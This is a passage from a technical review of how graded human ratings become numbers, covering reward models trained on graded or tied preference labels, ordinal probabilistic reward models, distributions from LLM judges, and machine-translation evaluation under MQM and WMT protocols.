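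They trained two small language models as reward models, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Gemma 2 with two billion, and ran each combination five times. The familiar test data were 1,024 pairs held out from the same dataset, and the unfamiliar data came from RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | Llama, familiar | Llama, unfamiliar | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, unfamiliar |
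|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

On familiar data, the choice of labels changed accuracy by half a point at most, about as much as repeated runs varied. On unfamiliar data, adding a tie option to the two-way labels raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both Llama and Gemma. Going from three levels to five added another 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

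Two features of the design favour the finer labels. First, the two-way labels came from weighted coin flips, so a pair with a share of 0.65 had a 35 per cent chance of a label that contradicted the large reward model. The dataset's own two-way labels, without the added randomness, would have been a more realistic baseline. Second, the large reward model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so labels that preserve more of its scores, and therefore more of what it had learned, help on that benchmark in particular. An annotator's grade doesn't contain such precise information.

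The gain also depends on the loss function. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with a hinge loss, which their theorem also covers. This loss stops pushing two scores apart once the preferred response scores higher by a fixed amount. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was 75.8 per cent with two levels, 76.2 with three, 76.6 with five and 78.0 with exact shares. The gain from adding a tie as a third level shrank to 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

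### Replacing clear preferences with ties

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the percentage of ties.

| Tied pairs (%) | Llama, familiar | Llama, unfamiliar | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25 | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75 | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
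| 100 | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

They conclude that some ties help. In support of this, accuracy on familiar data rises by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, but the results on unfamiliar data show no consistent pattern. More surprisingly, accuracy falls little when only a quarter of the pairs have a preferred response. If every pair were a tie, a reward model could fit the data by giving every response the same score, and it would not learn to rank them.

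Ties probably help by limiting how far apart the scores in a pair can move. Under the sampling rule for three levels, every untied label favours the response that the large reward model scored higher, so without ties, training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Gemma's loss, measured against the large model's shares, was 6.48 without ties and about 0.6 with 25 to 75 per cent ties.

Sorting pairs by label also breaks the assumption. Among pairs with a share of 0.8, the untied ones have an average label of 1. A developer who drops ties from human data introduces the same kind of error, so the reward model overestimates how widely people agree.

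### Strength of preference and breadth of agreement

The assumption can fail if a grade records how strongly the annotator prefers a response. Suppose everyone finds the first response slightly better. On a two-way form, everyone picks it and the average label is 1. On a graded form, everyone chooses "slightly better" and the average is 0.75. The true share cannot be both, so the assumption fails for at least one format. Training on the two-way labels would increase the difference between the rewards without limit, while training on the graded labels would stop at a difference of 1.10.

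This goes beyond one extreme case. Let A be the share of people who find the first response better and B the share who find it slightly better. Let C be the share who find the second response slightly better. Everyone else finds the second response better and contributes 0 to both averages, which are

two-way average = A + B,
graded average = A + 0.75B + 0.25C.

These are equal only if B = C, meaning that slight preferences for the first response are as common as slight preferences for the second. If 90 per cent of people prefer the first response, at most 10 per cent of all people can find it only slightly better, and at least 80 per cent must find it plainly better. Human judgements are unlikely to follow this rule, because nearly everybody may agree that one response is slightly better. Replacing 0.75 and 0.25 with another symmetric pair, such as 0.6 and 0.4, gives the same condition.

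An average of 0.75 can also describe a divided population, in which 75 per cent of people find the first response plainly better and 25 per cent the second. The loss treats this pair the same as the pair whose first response everybody judged "slightly better". But choosing the first response would disappoint a quarter of the users in the divided case and nobody in the unanimous one.

Liu and colleagues can reply that they propose to change what the grade means. Their annotation guideline would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population thinks the first response is better, and that "slightly worse" means 25 per cent does. An annotator who expects everyone to prefer the first response, however slightly, should then choose "better". If annotators forecast correctly, the unanimous case gives an average of 1 in both formats.

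The guideline removes the contradiction by having annotators report their own choice on the two-way form and forecast other people's choices on the graded form. The forecasts have to be right on average, and Galton's competition is weak evidence that they will be, because his competitors guessed a physical weight, whereas annotators have to guess other people's opinions. If annotators tend to avoid the ends of the scale, their labels move towards 0.5, and averaging over more annotators does not correct the shift. Even annotators who all correctly forecast a share of 0.8 would average 0.75 if each chose the nearest level. Their average would be 0.8 only if one in five chose the top level instead.

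The number attached to "slightly better" is also a convention. It is 75 per cent in the proposed guideline, 70 per cent in an example in the paper's conclusion, 60 per cent in the lay summary and 80 per cent for the corresponding level in the experiments. Any of these can work if annotators see the number before they grade. If they graded without seeing one, changing the number from 60 to 80 per cent raises the target difference in reward from 0.41 to 1.39, even though their judgements are the same.

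### What human grades reveal about agreement

The human data discussed so far come from people who reported their own preferences, so they can only show how closely the strength of a preference is related to how many people share it. A more direct test would be to give annotators the guideline and compare their forecasts with the choices of a large independent sample.

The strength of a preference is somewhat related to how many people share it, since Llama 2's annotators agreed less on close pairs. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24 per cent of the pairs in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. It measures each annotator's preference by the difference between the overall scores they gave the two responses, and counts a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant. One annotator's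 strong preference therefore doesn't reliably show that nearly everyone agrees. Comparing this figure with the rate of disagreement around slight preferences would show how much information the grade adds.

*ResponseRank* reverses the inference when it infers the strength of a preference from annotator agreement. It assumes only that stronger preferences tend to have higher agreement within a group of comparable judgements, and it does not assign a fixed percentage to any grade. This weaker assumption fits the evidence better, because the strength of a preference can be related to the share of people who hold it without being equal to that share.

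The soft label's low averages in the tests by Afsharrad and colleagues are weak evidence against the framework. All six methods in their main comparison used the grades, so the comparison does not test whether graded labels beat two-way ones. The annotators also had not graded according to stated percentages, so the results are stronger evidence against assigning probabilities by hand to ordinary grades than against the guideline.

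A developer with several annotators per pair can estimate the share, s, without asking anyone to forecast it. If three representative annotators each pick a favourite, the average of their choices is an unbiased estimate of s. At a true share of 0.8, its variance is 0.053, slightly lower than the 0.06 of a single three-level label that satisfies the assumption. This method takes three judgements instead of one, but it does not depend on what "slightly better" means, and the developer can still record the strength of each preference separately.

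## Reward models that predict a distribution over rating levels

Reward models usually give each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which gives each response a probability for every level of a nine-point scale. These probabilities distinguish a response that is reliably a 5 from one that is equally likely to be a 2 or an 8, although both average 5. Developers can train OPRM on plain comparisons between responses, so nobody has to grade a response from 1 to 9.

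### How two distributions produce a winner

OPRM is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains a response and a rating scale, on which 1 to 3 means bad performance, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. The prompt ends with "Score:". Like any language model, OPRM assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then rescales the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 so that they add up to 1.

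Write p(i) for the probability that the preferred response is at level i, and q(j) for the probability that the other response is at level j. The chance that the preferred response wins is

P(win) = the sum of p(i) × q(j) over all pairs of levels with i > j,

and the loss is −log P(win). A small example with three levels shows how this works.

| Level | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
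| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A wins if it is at level 2 and B is at level 1 (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), or if it is at level 3 and B is lower (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40). A's chance of winning is therefore 0.55, B's is 0.16, and the chance of a tie is 0.29. The formula counts only cases where i is strictly greater than j, so a tie is a win for neither response. If annotators preferred A, the loss is 0.60.

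Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already trained a similar model, but they counted a tie as half a win for each side. Counting ties this way would raise A's chance of winning to 0.695 and lower the loss to 0.36. OPRM's stricter rule pushes the two distributions apart until they rarely overlap.

### Anchoring the levels with "good", "normal" and "bad"

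The model can learn from comparisons that one response belongs above another, but not that a rating of 7 means a good response. Only the wording of the prompt ties the levels to a standard of quality. The paper therefore adds a training step called Region Flooding Tuning, which uses a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response. Good responses belong at levels 7 to 9, normal ones at 4 to 6 and bad ones at 1 to 3.

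In the simplest version, the sum for P(win) includes only pairs of levels that match the labels. Suppose the preferred response is labeled good and the other normal, and the model puts 0.8 and 0.7 of their probability in the right ranges. P(win) is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Probability outside the right range adds nothing to P(win), so training moves it inside. But once the probability for a good response is between levels 7 and 9, moving it from 7 to 9 doesn't change P(win), so training doesn't separate the two responses further.

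"Flooding" restores that incentive by adding neighbouring pairs of levels to the sum, so that the square of permitted pairs grows into a triangle. The paper shows the triangles in a diagram but gives no formula. If each is the smallest triangle that contains its square, a good response and a normal one can be anywhere from 4 to 9 as long as the good one is higher. A good response would have to be at least four levels above a bad one. The anchoring would then be looser than with the squares, since a pair with the good response at level 5 and the bad one at level 1 would have zero loss.

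One training run can include both labelled and unlabelled pairs because both losses come from the same table of level pairs. The loss for an unlabelled pair uses every entry in which the preferred response has the higher level, and the loss for a labelled pair uses the entries its labels allow.

The boundaries between the three ranges are also set by hand. In one test, switching to a scale from 0 to 9 with ranges of 0 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 9 changed the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Ranking accuracy therefore seems to depend little on the boundaries, even though a score of 6 counts as "good" under one scheme and "normal" under the other.

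### The claimed gains and their baselines

The paper reports that OPRM improves on earlier reward models by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent. It tests OPRM on RewardBench, RMB, and two tests from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, PPE-Preference and PPE-Correctness. The table shows three of the baselines and the 32-billion-parameter version of OPRM, which had the highest average.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE-Preference | PPE-Correctness | RMB | Average |
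|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM with anchoring | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 66.8 |

The gains are the differences in percentage points between OPRM's average and those of the best baseline, GPT-4o, and the worst, Skywork-Reward. These models differ from OPRM in size, training data and underlying language model, so the gains are weak evidence of the value of predicting a distribution. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model beats OPRM on both PPE tests. In a fairer comparison, training the same 32-billion-parameter language model with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

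Anchoring changed the average score by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points for the models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It raised scores on PPE-Correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points and lowered scores on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4. The paper suggests that noisy labels caused the mixed results. GPT-4o had graded each response on several qualities, and the average grade determined the label. People then corrected the labels of wrong answers in maths and code, so the labels should be most reliable for such tasks.

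The detailed results don't fit this explanation well. Scores in RewardBench's reasoning category (maths and code) fell by 5.7 to 11.6 points at the four model sizes, while scores in the other categories changed much less and often improved. A possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that the anchored model relies less on the formatting differences that give away correct maths answers in RewardBench. If so, the lower score would not mean worse judgement.

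Anchoring helps more with judging whether a response is good enough. On RewardBench responses sorted into bad, normal and good, it reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also helped to check the correct answers for this test, which favours the anchored model somewhat.

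A test on role-play dialogues used labels from human experts. The training set combined 31,000 labelled examples with an equal amount of unlabelled general data. The anchored model scored 70.2 overall, against 68.1 for OPRM without anchoring and 66.3 for a Bradley-Terry model. A second Bradley-Terry model, which also used the labels, with weights of 1, 3 or 10 depending on how far apart they were, scored 67.9. On pairs alone, the anchored model led this second model by only half a point, 75.8 to 75.3. Its larger overall lead came from measures such as how often the top-scoring response was one that experts had labelled "good".

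### Several peaks and several raters

According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. It can represent a response that some annotators grade 3 and others grade 5. But the formula for P(win) treats the levels of the two responses as independent, which they aren't when annotators differ in strictness.

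Suppose half the raters are strict and give A a 3 and B a 2, while the other half are lenient and give A a 5 and B a 4. Everyone prefers A. A's distribution has peaks at 3 and 5, and B's has peaks at 2 and 4. If the levels are independent, each combination has a probability of one quarter:

| A's level | B's level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A wins |
| 3 | 4 | B wins |
| 5 | 2 | A wins |
| 5 | 4 | A wins |

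A's chance of winning is only 75 per cent. B's one win comes from comparing a strict rater's grade for A with a lenient rater's grade for B, but in real comparisons one person judges both responses.

Training on comparisons would not teach the model these distributions either. A wins every comparison, so the model can reduce its loss from 0.29 under the correct distributions to zero by always putting A at 5 and B at 4. This removes the two peaks that reflected the two groups of raters. A Bradley-Terry model would not have this problem, because a rater's strictness cancels out within each comparison.

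Peaks can also appear without any groups. Suppose two responses are so similar that annotators choose between them at random. If the model spreads both responses evenly over the nine levels, ties reduce each one's chance of winning to 4/9, and the average loss is 0.81. If it always puts the first at 5 and the second at 1 or 9 with equal probability, there are no ties and the loss falls to 0.69. OPRM's treatment of ties thus favours a two-peaked distribution for a response that nobody feels strongly about.

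Even distributions that match the human grades exactly don't show which grades came from the same rater. If half the raters give responses A and B a 5 and the other half give both a 1, every rater considers them equal. If half instead give A a 5 and B a 1, and the other half do the reverse, half prefer A and half prefer B, but the two distributions are the same as before. In the strict-and-lenient example, anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent of raters could prefer A without changing the distributions. The share is 50 per cent if half the raters give A a 5 and B a 2, and the rest give A a 3 and B a 4.

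Medical statisticians know this problem from trials in which each patient receives only one of two treatments. *Who's Winning?* (2026) notes that such data cannot identify the joint distribution of a patient's two outcomes. It calls it Hand's paradox when comparing independent draws from the two treatments' outcomes gives a different answer from comparing both outcomes for the same patient. In an example in *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), independent draws favour the treatment by odds of 1.86, or about 65 per cent, but only 31 per cent of patients would do better with it.

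Unlike these statisticians, developers can have the same person grade both responses. They need to do this and record who gave which grade to keep the information. A model could then predict a separate pair of distributions for each rater or group of raters, calculate the chance that one response beats the other within each, and average the results. In the example, A always wins among both the strict and the lenient raters, so the average is 100 per cent. Alternatively, a model that takes both responses as input could predict a probability for every pair of grades.

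OPRM's data do not allow this. The general training data record only which response in each pair was preferred, and the role-play labels count only if at least two experts agreed, which removes some of the disagreement. The paper also uses "disagreement" in a narrower sense, for cases where two annotators prefer the same response but differ over how much better it is. None of its experiments compares a predicted distribution with grades from several people. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains AI judges to match the distribution of human ratings. This gives the peaks a basis in real grades but still doesn't show how one rater's grades relate to each other.

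A predicted spread can still be useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on comparisons judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without recording which standard applied to each. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. When they scored responses by the mean of the predicted distribution, the harmful answer scored higher in 32.1 per cent of cases. Scoring by a value near the bottom of the distribution reduced this to 13.4 per cent. The figure for an ordinary reward model was 25.1 per cent. The spread evidently reflected some of the conflict between the two standards, but Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions such a model estimates the distribution accurately.

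### Expected scores and the spacing of levels

Without anchoring, OPRM's training loss depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order would not change it. But the model scores a response by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results. Much like regression on ratings, this expected score assumes equal steps between levels, so the choice of numbers can change which of two responses scores higher. This happened with systems A and B, one always rated 3 and the other rated 2 or 5. P(win) ranks the two systems equally, because each wins half the time.

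Language models used as judges produce similar distributions, even without special training as reward models. *TrustJudge* (2025) scores a response by the expected value over the judge's levels instead of the most likely level. The expected value can separate two responses that share a most likely level but differ in the rest of their distributions. Using it again assumes equal steps between levels.

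*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the expected value with rules that use only the order of the levels. The LLM judges graded responses from 1 to 9. The table gives the judges' accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Rule | Assumes equal steps | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely level | no | 84.0 | 72.2 |
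| Expected level | yes | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| Chance of winning, levels independent | no | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Comparison at equal ranks | no | 87.9 | 79.0 |

Comparing responses by their most likely level does worst, mainly because it produces many ties, in 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama. The other three rules are almost equally accurate, so the assumption of equal steps made little difference here. In most of these pairs, one response's distribution probably dominates the other's, in which case all three rules pick the same winner.

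The last rule orders the grades in each distribution from lowest to highest and compares the two distributions at every point. In the strict-and-lenient example, it compares 3 with 2 and 5 with 4, so A wins at every point. This is correct if the same raters are strict about both responses. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the rule gives a tie at every point, which hides the disagreement.

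The spread of an AI judge's distribution also depends on the prompt. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o write a short explanation before grading, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The responses were the same, so a narrow distribution does not show that people would agree about them. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the single chosen grade, but the best range of levels varied with the judge and the dataset. A developer who uses expected scores therefore has to test the range as well as the spacing.

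## Machine translation: error severity weights and the stability of system rankings

Researchers who rank machine translation systems also have to turn grades into numbers, but many grade the individual errors in a translation instead of the whole translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that two EU research projects developed, a professional translator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. A table of weights converts the errors into penalty points, and the system with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

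In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard set of weights and used it to re-evaluate translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that ranks systems. Under their guidelines, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important part of the text. A minor error wouldn't confuse or mislead the reader, but the reader would notice it. Raters could mark matters of personal preference as neutral.

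| Severity | Category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation (text too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

Raters marked at most five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence, so a segment's penalty runs from 0 to 25. A system's score is its average penalty over all segments and raters.

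### How much a major error counts

The weights can decide which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose that on the same segments system A makes ten minor errors, while system B makes one major error and three minor ones. If a minor error counts 1 and a major error counts 5, A has 10 points and B has 8, so B ranks first. If a major error counts 10, B has 13 points, so A ranks first. The two systems tie if a major error counts 7.

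The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for major errors, but Freitag and colleagues chose 5. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled their data to see how stable the system ranking was under each. They judged that 5 best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. This is a good reason to use 5 for ranking systems, but it does not show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one. A hospital that translates dosage instructions might want a much higher weight for major errors. It might also want the "critical" level, which the standard weights at 100. Freitag and colleagues dropped that level because they expected raters to apply it too subjectively.

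In the study's own data, the choice between weights of 5 and 10 for major errors made little difference to the rankings. The published results list the points from major and minor errors separately, so readers can recalculate the rankings with a different weight, scaling the penalty for a non-translation in proportion. For English to German, all three human translations have fewer major points and fewer minor points than any machine system, so they lead under any positive weights, just as a dominant distribution of grades leads under any increasing codes. For Chinese to English, a weight of 10 changes the order of only two systems, which were originally 0.01 points apart. Major errors already supply about 85 per cent of the machine systems' points for that language pair, so raising their weight further changes little.

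### Professional translators and crowd workers

The original WMT 2020 ratings used a scale from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the source text. Freitag and colleagues also asked crowd workers and professional translators to rate the same translations from 0 to 6. A different group of professionals did the MQM ratings. The table gives the rank of each set of Chinese-to-English translations under all four procedures.

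| Translations | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

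The WMT ranking puts 18 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from MQM, as many as expected from a random ranking. It places the human translation last, while the professionals prefer both human translations to every machine system.

The two middle columns separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the form. Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6 but disagreed about the order of 17 out of 44 pairs. The two groups of professionals used different forms and did not contradict each other on any pair. The choice of raters therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of form. However, some of the crowd's disagreement may be noise, since each segment received three professional ratings but only one crowd rating.

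For English to German, WMT ranked one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten, while MQM ranked it third. Expertise alone does not explain the results, because the WMT raters for this language pair were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers. They produced an average of only 0.47 usable ratings per segment and judged different systems on different documents. Under MQM, three raters judged every segment, and each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents.

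### When raters see different systems

Even trained professionals differ in strictness. In the Chinese-to-English data of Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient rater gave an average penalty of 3.50 and the strictest gave 6.27, while the machine systems' average penalties ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. The raters judged partly different documents, which may explain some of that gap, but if raters are assigned carelessly, their differences in strictness could outweigh the differences between systems.

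Suppose system A really is better than system B, and the two raters would give these average penalties:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 4 | 5 |
| Lenient rater | 2 | 3 |

If the strict rater judges only A and the lenient rater judges only B, A gets a penalty of 4 and B gets 3, so B ranks first even though it is the worse system. If the strict rater instead judges both systems on half of the source texts and the lenient rater judges both on the other half, A averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and B averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4, so A ranks first.

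To see why, write each penalty as q(system) + s(rater), where q is the system's contribution and s is the rater's strictness. With separate assignment the difference is

q(A) − q(B) + s(strict) − s(lenient) = −1 + 2 = 1,

and with shared assignment each rater contributes the same s to both systems, which leaves q(A) − q(B) = −1.

A rater's strictness cancels out exactly only if it adds the same amount to both systems' penalties. A rater who doubles every penalty would give A a 4 instead of a 2 and B a 6 instead of a 3. Shared assignment would still put A first, but this rater's texts would count twice as much toward the size of its lead. Shared assignment also can't remove a rater's bias against one system's style. Some raters, for example, mark down literal or free translations.

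### Stable ranking probability

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much such design choices matter. They collected MQM ratings from professional translators for 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems from WMT 2022, with three ratings of every translation. They then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many studies with the same design, and counted how often one study's results supported another's.

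Stable ranking probability is

(number of ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first) / (number of ordered pairs of studies).

The second study confirms the first if every statistically significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, even if it is not significant there. Suppose that in study 1, A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D. In study 2, A is again significantly better than B, but D is ahead of C, though not significantly. Study 2 does not confirm study 1, but study 1 confirms study 2, so the probability for these two studies is 0.5.

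The measure gives no partial credit when only some of the significant differences recur. If a study finds 20 significant differences and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of recurring, there is only a 54 per cent chance that all 20 will recur. Riley and colleagues wanted this strictness because ordinary rank correlations mostly reflect pairs of systems so far apart that almost any study would order them correctly. However, any second study confirms a first one that found no significant differences, so a design too small to detect anything would score a perfect 1. A high score is therefore informative only alongside the number of significant differences the studies detect.

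Stability improved most when the same rater scored all systems' outputs for a source document. Compared with unrestricted assignment, this roughly doubled stability for English to German and helped considerably for English to Chinese. An intermediate design gave each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system but let them come from different documents. This cancels out a rater's general strictness, but not strictness that depends on the text, and it generally did less well.

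The results on how to divide work among raters conflict. Rankings were more stable for English to German when all raters did equal shares, but for English to Chinese when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues connect this to the English-to-Chinese raters agreeing less than the English-to-German raters on single documents but more on the overall ranking. A few raters who each judge many documents then produce much the same ranking, whichever raters are chosen. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training and clear guidelines to reduce differences between raters.

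The simulation may slightly favour unequal shares. In the English-to-Chinese data, one group of three raters judged half of the documents and another group judged the rest. If one rater from each group rates all of that group's documents, two simulated studies have a one in nine chance of using the same two people, in which case their ratings are identical and the studies are certain to agree. A stable ranking can also be wrong, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. Always using the same rater would make a ranking more repeatable but would also build that person's preferences into every result.

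### When normalising helps and when it removes real differences

An analyst can also try to correct for strictness after the ratings are in. The usual method is the z-score,

z = (penalty − rater's mean) / (rater's standard deviation),

which gives every rater the same mean and the same spread. Riley and colleagues found that it made rankings more stable, with modest gains when each rater had judged all systems on the same documents and larger gains when assignment was unrestricted or the workload very uneven. A second method multiplies each rater's scores so that all raters have the same mean, and a third also gives more weight to raters who found more errors. Their effects were less consistent.

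With shared assignment, subtracting a rater's mean changes every system's average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Any gain from z-scores must then come from dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which stops raters with widely spread penalties from dominating the average.

Without shared assignment, subtracting each rater's mean can remove the difference the study is meant to measure. In the example where the strict rater saw only A and the lenient one only B, both systems would average zero after normalisation, which removes B's false lead but also A's real advantage. A partial imbalance removes part of the difference. Suppose two equally strict raters give every output from A a 2 and every output from B a 3, but the first judges eight outputs from A and two from B, and the second judges two from A and eight from B. Their means are 2.2 and 2.8. Subtracting these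 leaves A with an average of −0.32 and B with 0.32, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.64.

Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can cause a similar problem even if every rater judges both systems. Suppose one rater scores easy texts and gives A a penalty of 1 and B a penalty of 2, while another scores hard texts and gives A 10 and B 4. The raw average penalties are 5.5 for A and 3 for B. After normalisation the systems tie, because A's small lead on the easy texts counts as much as its serious failures on the hard ones. Normalisation would be correct if the texts were equally hard and the second rater just used a wider range of penalties for the same errors. Researchers can tell the two cases apart from the ratings only if the raters also judge some of the same texts.

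Normalising therefore removes real differences when raters' batches differ in their mix of systems, or in the true gaps in quality between those systems. Randomly assigning enough documents makes the second kind of difference small on average. The 2020 WMT data fall well short of this standard because raters scored different systems on different documents. DeepMind's Chinese-to-English system ranked first on raw scores and sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans moved from fifth to first. Their raw scores were only half a point apart on a 100-point scale, so even a small correction could change their order, and we cannot tell from these figures which order was right.

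Some raters also appear lenient because they overlook errors. Rescaling their penalties cannot correct this, because it does not identify which translations contain the missed errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit existing MQM annotations, and found that annotation quality improved mostly because the second pass caught missed errors.

### How many ratings a ranking needs

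Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings a study needs by simulating smaller studies from their full dataset. They compared each smaller study's ranking with the full ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. To reach an expected tau of 0.9, a study needed 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. The Chinese-to-English test set had only 2,000 segments, so a study of that size would have to add texts or collect multiple ratings per segment.

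The Chinese-to-English systems were closer together relative to the size of their penalties, so their order is harder to establish. Even a tau of 0.9 corresponds to slightly more than two wrongly ordered pairs out of the 45 that ten systems form. The full ranking also came from the same six raters as the simulated ones, so the estimates do not show how many ratings other raters would need to reproduce it.

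For a fixed number of ratings, covering more texts is better. Freitag and colleagues found that 900 ratings gave more accurate scores when spread over three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than over longer stretches of fewer documents. Riley and colleagues found that rating each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice. In their data, differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between raters.

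This advice applies when trained professionals do the rating and the goal is to rank systems. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work that needed at least 15 crowd ratings per item for a reliable score. A single rating per item also doesn't show whether another person would have disagreed, so it is a poor choice for a dataset that somebody will later use to study disagreement.

A developer can also choose the sample more carefully and correct the estimate for the sample's difficulty. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the average penalty one rater would give a system across all segments, using ratings of only 5 to 50 per cent of them. They spread the sample evenly over documents and used automatic quality scores, available for every segment, to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. For Chinese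 to English, this reduced the average error from 0.290 to 0.224 points. That error is still larger than many gaps between neighbouring systems, although some of it would cancel out if the study used the same segments for every system.

### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, WMT used MQM for only two of 16 language pairs and a newer protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for the other 14 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). ESA annotators also highlight minor and major errors, but they don't categorize them, and they then give each segment a score from 0 to 100. Because each annotator decides how much a major error lowers the score, ESA brings back the differences in scale use that fixed weights limit.

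The organisers collected two ESA ratings per segment, against the 2024 advice on ratings per item, partly to measure agreement and to test automatic metrics. Every annotator also completed the same control task, which makes it possible to estimate each annotator's strictness. Agreement on these tasks, measured as a correlation, ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. These correlations are weak evidence about the stability of the rankings, because they depend strongly on the range of translation quality. The Arabic systems' average scores ran from 0.9 to 78.5, while all the Maasai translations scored below 10.

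Kocmi and colleagues rank systems by their average score and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which to treat as distinguishable. The test uses the ranks of the differences on individual segments, not their sizes, so the size of the gap between two averages doesn't determine whether the difference is significant. For English to Chinese, the test separated the top two systems, which scored 88.4 and 88.2. It also takes the annotators' scores as given, so a significant result suggests that the difference would hold for similar texts, but not necessarily for other annotators.

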